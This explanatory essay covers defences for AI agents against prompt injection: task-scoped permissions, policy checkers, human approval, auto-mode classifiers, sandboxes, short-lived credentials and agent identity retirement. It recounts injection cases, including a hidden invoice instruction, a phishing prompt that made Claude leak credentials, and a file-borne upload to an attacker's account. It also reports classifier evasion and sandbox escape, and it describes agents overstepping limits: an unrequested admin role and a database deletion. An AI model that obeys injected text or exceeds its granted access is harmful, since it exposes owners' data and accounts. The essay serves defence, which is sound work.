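Without limits outside the model, the owner depends on the model to resist every attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, pairing each request with five hostile instructions. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79.05% against agents that planned first. Newer models can do much better. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the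 time on a single attempt in a standard test, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt. An attacker can send any number of emails, so limiting what a misled agent can do is still worthwhile.

### Permissions for a single task

Task-scoped permissions apply least privilege to one job at a time. A program outside the model grants only the access the job requires and revokes it when the job is done. Training and privilege labels can lead a model to choose narrower tools, but the program enforces these limits whatever the model chooses.

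Suppose the small business owner asks the agent to read the printer's latest email thread and reply once, saying that payment will go out on Friday. An ordinary mail token usually covers the whole mailbox, so a separate checking program should hold it instead of the agent. That program also holds a short list of what this job allows: reading that thread and sending one message to the printer's address before the end of the day.

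When the model requests an action, the checking program compares the details, such as the thread and the recipient, with the list. If they match, it contacts the mail service itself and passes the result to the agent. The agent never receives the token, so an attacker can't make it email the token to anyone.

Now suppose the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to find password-reset emails and forward them to a stranger.

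| What the agent attempts | With a token for the whole mailbox | With permission for this job |
|---|---|---|
| Read the printer's thread | Works | Works |
| Search for password-reset emails | Works | Refused |
| Forward the thread to a stranger | Works | Refused |
| Reply to the printer | Works | Works once |
| Send the printer a correction | Works | Refused until the owner allows it |
| Reply to the printer with false information | Works | Works, if it is the first reply |

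The narrow permission limits an attacker to one thread and one reply, whereas broad access exposes the whole mailbox and every account whose password can be reset through it. But the narrow permission also requires the owner to step in when the job changes, even for a small correction. Neither permission stops a false reply to the printer, because a false reply goes to the same recipient as a true one.

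Finding the right thread is difficult in practice, because an agent that searches the mailbox for the invoice will see other people's emails. The checking program therefore has to do the search, perhaps returning only the newest thread from the printer's address. Attackers also have reason to target the checking program, since it holds the powerful token, but it is ordinary software that doesn't take instructions from emails.

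### Experiments with rules outside the model

Several research groups have tested rules of this kind. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, divides the work between a planner, a policy check, an executor and an auditor, so the model that proposes an action does not carry it out. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a cloud platform that applies written rules to an agent's requests. *APPA* (2026) uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go.

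| Test | Attack success, without rules → with rules | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| *AGENTCAP*, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | Tasks completed under attack: 73.61% → 74.88% |
| *AGENTCAP*, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | Tasks completed under attack: 75.68% → 75.04% |
| Jing | 98.3% → 7.7% | 11.1% of legitimate actions refused |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | 99.5% → 0%, for attempts to gain privilege | More correct tool calls than under attack without rules |
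| *APPA* | 30.0–39.5% → 0% | Tasks completed: 90.0–92.5% → 69.2–76.7% |

The AGENTCAP results are the most encouraging. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the rules stopped most attacks and hardly affected the number of completed tasks. On a second benchmark, task completion under attack fell by three to four percentage points. When AGENTCAP refuses a request, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish.

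The design of the rules also affects how many tasks agents complete. With Progent, another system of permission rules, agents completed 68.04% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 78.35% with AGENTCAP. Under attack, they completed 59.64% with Progent and 74.88% with AGENTCAP.

In Jing's test, the policy check refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If office work resembled the benchmark, an agent that attempted 20 legitimate actions overnight would have about two refused, and one refusal may be enough to leave a job unfinished. When Jing reran 66 of the attacks in a sandbox, the overall success rate was almost the same (7.6%), but the results for individual attacks often differed, so the overall rate is more reliable than any claim about which attacks succeed.

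The Omega result is weaker evidence because the researchers listed possible attacks, wrote a rule against each and tested those rules with imitation tools. The rate of 0% may not hold for attacks they did not think of. The drop in completed tasks under APPA is probably less serious than it looks, because some of the tasks that the unprotected agents completed may also have included a successful attack.

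These rules limit the harm a misled model can do, but they do not make the model harder to mislead. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates the two effects. The researchers sampled 6,393 decisions that five models made after reading hostile text, and replayed the same decisions under broad and narrow permissions. No harmful action ran under narrow permissions. Tying the token to one program, or adding a separate service to check policy, made no further difference. The researchers caution that they built the tasks themselves, so other tasks may not produce the same result.

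An owner who sees no damage therefore can't conclude that the model is resisting attacks. If somebody later replaces the narrow permission with a token for the whole mailbox, perhaps to make a new task work, the same hostile emails could start to do damage.

Attacks that use the same type of action as the legitimate task are the hardest to stop. *Bounded Agents* simulated a model that the attacker fully controlled. In 14 of the remaining failures (78%), the rules could not distinguish the attack from the legitimate task by the type of action. Two of these failures involved changing a scheduled payment in tasks that allowed that type of change.

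A payment rule can fix the recipient and the amount as well as the type of action, just as the email rule above fixes the address. Such rules protect only the details that somebody thought to restrict. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AGENTCAP used a value that the policy did not cover, or one from a field that the policy had not labelled. Others used no tools and only changed the agent's answer. For example, the owner might ask for a summary of the printer's email, and the agent might report a criminal's bank account as the printer's. Rules about tools cannot stop the owner from then sending money to that account.

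### Human approval

The owner could approve the correction to the printer by hand. Approval is useful for actions that no rule anticipated, but it only protects people who read the request, understand it and refuse when something is wrong.

Users of Claude Code approve roughly 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are routine and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do refuse things when they can see a whole job instead of a single command.

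Anthropic also ran a controlled test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky) reviews each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed.

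Approval fatigue, the tendency to become less attentive as prompts accumulate, explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even at the start they missed about five in six, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real owners. On the other hand, they were professional testers who knew that somebody was evaluating them. Someone without their experience, such as a florist, would probably find the same commands harder to judge. Anthropic was also testing its own product, but these weaknesses do not easily explain such a large gap.

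Many users avoid prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's telemetry also shows that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Supervising the agent this way requires someone at the computer with enough skill to notice a problem.

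*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two commercial agent products in 2025. The developers of one product treated a user's request for a review as consent to everything the agent then did. The researchers showed that hostile instructions could reach the agent without being visible to the user, so even an attentive user could not refuse them. A list of permitted commands also failed to restrict the agent, because some of those commands had little-known functions that could run other commands.

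The person who approves an agent's actions can also pass on an attack. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A system that checks whether an action matches the user's request would not catch this attack, because the instruction was part of the user's request.

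Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures mostly come from asking too often, too vaguely or at the wrong time, and that better designs exist. Jing's system issues an approval that works once and only for the exact action the person saw, so an agent can't get approval for one command and run another. OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model* describes a similar check that ties the approval to the command and its folder, then checks again that both match immediately before the command runs.

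Approvals don't have to stop an overnight job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online logins, describes a method called CIBA. The agent sends its request to the owner's phone and carries on with other work until the owner answers. If the correction to the printer can wait until breakfast, the owner loses very little. But South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will approve them by reflex.

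### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. In auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

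In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. This was the kind of over-privileged choice measured in the tool experiments. Auto mode's classifier caught it before it took effect.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another model graded the harm. The result is consistent with the controlled test but is weaker evidence.

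In a separate test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding agent Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

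Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past auto mode's classifier. The classifier's miss rate was 7% even after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### OpenClaw's sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage when the model, the classifier and the owner all make the same mistake. OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's tools in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. According to OpenClaw, the standard container has no network access, keeps the system disk read-only and runs the tools as a non-root user. Without a network connection, a hijacked command can't send files out or download malware. The read-only disk and limited user account make it hard for the command to change the container itself.

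By default, tools in the sandbox use a separate working folder, not the agent's real one. The owner can share other folders with the sandbox, either read-only or writable, but OpenClaw blocks certain folders that hold credentials or system files, and the owner can't turn that block off.

These settings would block the connection to the mail server, but they would also block other parts of the original invoice task. The agent could not see the accounts folder until the owner shared it. A skill that needs Node would not run, because OpenClaw's standard container does not include Node. Installing Node from inside the container would require a network connection, a writable disk and root rights, and the sandbox provides none of these. The owner can fix each problem, but nearly every fix loosens a restriction.

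Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes the same complaint about sandboxes in general, describing them as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. But sandboxes can also save work. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, since the agent can act freely within a boundary that limits the consequences.

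Owners also need to check which conversations the sandbox covers. One OpenClaw setting puts group chats in the sandbox but runs tools from the owner's main chat directly on the computer. This helps against a stranger in a group, but if the owner asks about the inbox in the main chat, a hostile email reaches an agent running outside the sandbox.

OpenClaw 2.0 still leaves the sandbox off by default. In The Register on 31 August 2026, the day after the release, Brandon Vigliarolo criticised the project for making OpenClaw easier to install without changing this default. He also objected that OpenClaw stored passwords and API keys without encryption, and that the new shared sessions had no network or file-system boundaries between users. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) credited the release with keeping requested credentials out of the chat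 history and showing where plug-ins come from.

The computing centre of United Nations University accepts OpenClaw's single-operator design for a personal assistant on the owner's machine, but says the design becomes a security failure when used across an organisation. The Register's criticism also applies to individuals, because an easier installation attracts people who are less likely to know that the sandbox exists. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, by Li and colleagues, lists a similar agent, NanoClaw, which runs in a container by default and aims for simplicity.

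### Virtual machines and separate computers

Anthropic's Cowork uses a stronger form of isolation, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic chose it because Cowork's users are mostly office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands. The virtual machine can access only the folders that the user selects. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletion, which would prevent some of the worst accidents. Login credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

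Isolation has drawbacks. Cowork originally ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so it became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

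A sandbox can also work as designed and still let data out. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to function. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting requests that carry any key other than the session's own.

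Anthropic concluded that allowing an agent to contact an address also allows it to use everything available there. In the invoice task, opening the sandbox to the mail server would therefore let the agent email anyone, unless a task-scoped rule also limited the recipients. The sandbox and the rule work much better together than either does alone.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, researchers found a way out of Claude Cowork's isolation. In the 2025 tests by Eykholt and colleagues, both products ran in containers with too little isolation, and one kept data from earlier sessions that later users might have been able to read.

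These failures support using several layers, but isolation still helps. An attacker who hijacks a default OpenClaw installation already has the owner's files, while one confined to a virtual machine needs an extra flaw to escape. An owner can go further and give the agent a separate computer, so that even an attacker who escapes completely can't reach anything on the main one. The agent can still use any accounts signed in on that computer, so the owner also has to limit its credentials.

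### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. OpenClaw can run coding sessions on throwaway machines called cloud workers. Each time its gateway sends work to one, it creates a new credential that expires after ten minutes. The gateway stores only a hash of the credential, a scrambled version that can confirm it but can't be turned back into it, so someone who copies the gateway's records doesn't get a usable credential.

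The machine uses this credential to connect to the gateway, which contacts the AI model on its behalf, so the machine doesn't need a key for the model. It can use only a fixed list of functions, and it can't give the gateway commands reserved for an owner. If an old machine reconnects after another has taken over the session, the gateway rejects the old machine.

According to OpenClaw's overview, the machine holds no standing GitHub credential. However, the more detailed OpenClaw page explains that the machine receives a working GitHub token during each turn, which the gateway can renew while the work continues. Other programs running under the same account on that machine can read the token. OpenClaw also leaves control of outbound network traffic to the company that provides the machine, so someone could send a stolen token off the machine unless the owner restricts outbound traffic through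 that company.

Ten minutes is also long enough for a program to do serious damage. The Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so a token that expired after ten minutes would not have stopped it. Short lifetimes protect better against an attacker who copies a token for later use, such as malware that finds an old OpenClaw data folder after the owner has removed the program. They protect much less while the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens.

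Short-lived access tokens add little protection if a long-lived refresh token is stored on the same disk, which is hard to avoid when an agent runs jobs overnight. OpenClaw's cloud workers partly solve this by keeping the long-lived credentials on the gateway, but the gateway then needs more protection.

Anthropic issues short-lived tokens for connecting Claude to outside systems, and nobody can cancel one before it expires. When an administrator removes one of these connections, called a gateway, Claude stops using it at once, but any token it already has stays valid for up to ten minutes. Services can check tokens against a list of cancelled ones, but this adds a lookup to every request. Waiting for expiry is usually tolerable when a token lasts ten minutes, but a token that lasts months must be revocable.

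### Retiring an agent's identity

Revoking tokens one at a time is practical for a home user with four or five connected services, but a company with hundreds of agents needs a way to find and remove everything that belongs to a given agent. The first step is to give each agent its own identity. Many agents currently act under their user's identity, so a service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, and cancelling the agent's access may also interrupt the user's.

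South recommends managing agents much as companies manage employee accounts. A central directory records who owns the agent, which groups it belongs to and which services it can use. When the company retires the agent, an administrator deletes its identity from the directory. The directory then sends the deletion to every connected service, which removes the agent's account and permissions.

The common standard for sending these changes is SCIM, which many companies already use when an employee leaves. A proposed extension adds a separate type of record for agents. South argues that the company has to permanently delete an agent's identity, not just revoke its current credentials, especially after a suspected break-in. Otherwise the agent, or whoever controls it, might obtain new credentials under the same identity.

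This approach works only if every service is connected to the directory and acts on the deletion. South's paper describes the agent extension as experimental and notes that vendors' identity systems for agents did not work well together in October 2025. A service that an employee connected privately would not receive the deletion, and a password that the agent found in a spreadsheet would still work. The company also has to run the uninstaller on the computer and search for anything else the agent installed.

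An individual can copy the most useful part of this by giving the agent its own accounts from the start. Closing the agent's login for the calendar or the file store then ends its access there without affecting the owner's. Cowork does something similar automatically by giving each session a limited token that can be revoked without signing the user out.

### Keeping agents off sensitive devices

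The simplest measure is to keep agents off any computer that holds anything important. This doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks or the sandbox having no flaws, and some governments have adopted it.

In March 2026, China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned about the security risks of OpenClaw. That month, Chinese authorities also restricted its use at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers. Reported concerns included data leaks and unauthorised deletion. The government did not try to stop all use of OpenClaw, and local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced plans to build an industry around it.

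Other official advice also focuses on what an agent can reach, including the Australian agency's advice after the gym-booking case. According to CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw on systems that contain sensitive data. CoClaw is a secondary source with an alarmist tone, so the exact wording of the warning is uncertain.

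These warnings show how officials judged the risk but are not evidence of how often attacks succeed. A bank or ministry doesn't need to know the attack rate to refuse a tool its staff can work without.

Bans are also hard to enforce. Seri, of the security company Zafran, told Fortune that there was little chance of suppressing people's curiosity about a system like OpenClaw. An employee who can't use it at work may install it on a personal laptop, which the employer has less control over but which is signed in to the same work mailbox. Offering staff an isolated machine with an approved agent would probably prevent more of this than a ban alone.

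Running an agent on a separate device helps only to the extent that the agent's accounts are separate too. Suppose the florist from the earlier example moves the agent to a spare laptop, leaves the files and saved tokens behind, and requires a phone code to reset the cloud storage, accounting and hosting passwords. If the agent still has access to the whole mailbox, it can reach the 20,000 emails and, through password resets, the five shopping accounts and their 600 records.

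If the florist instead gives the agent its own email address and forwards only the messages it should handle, the agent can reach only those messages and that one account. It can no longer search old mail, and its replies come from an address that customers may not recognise. But the florist can set this up in an afternoon without special software, and can end the agent's access to mail by closing the account.
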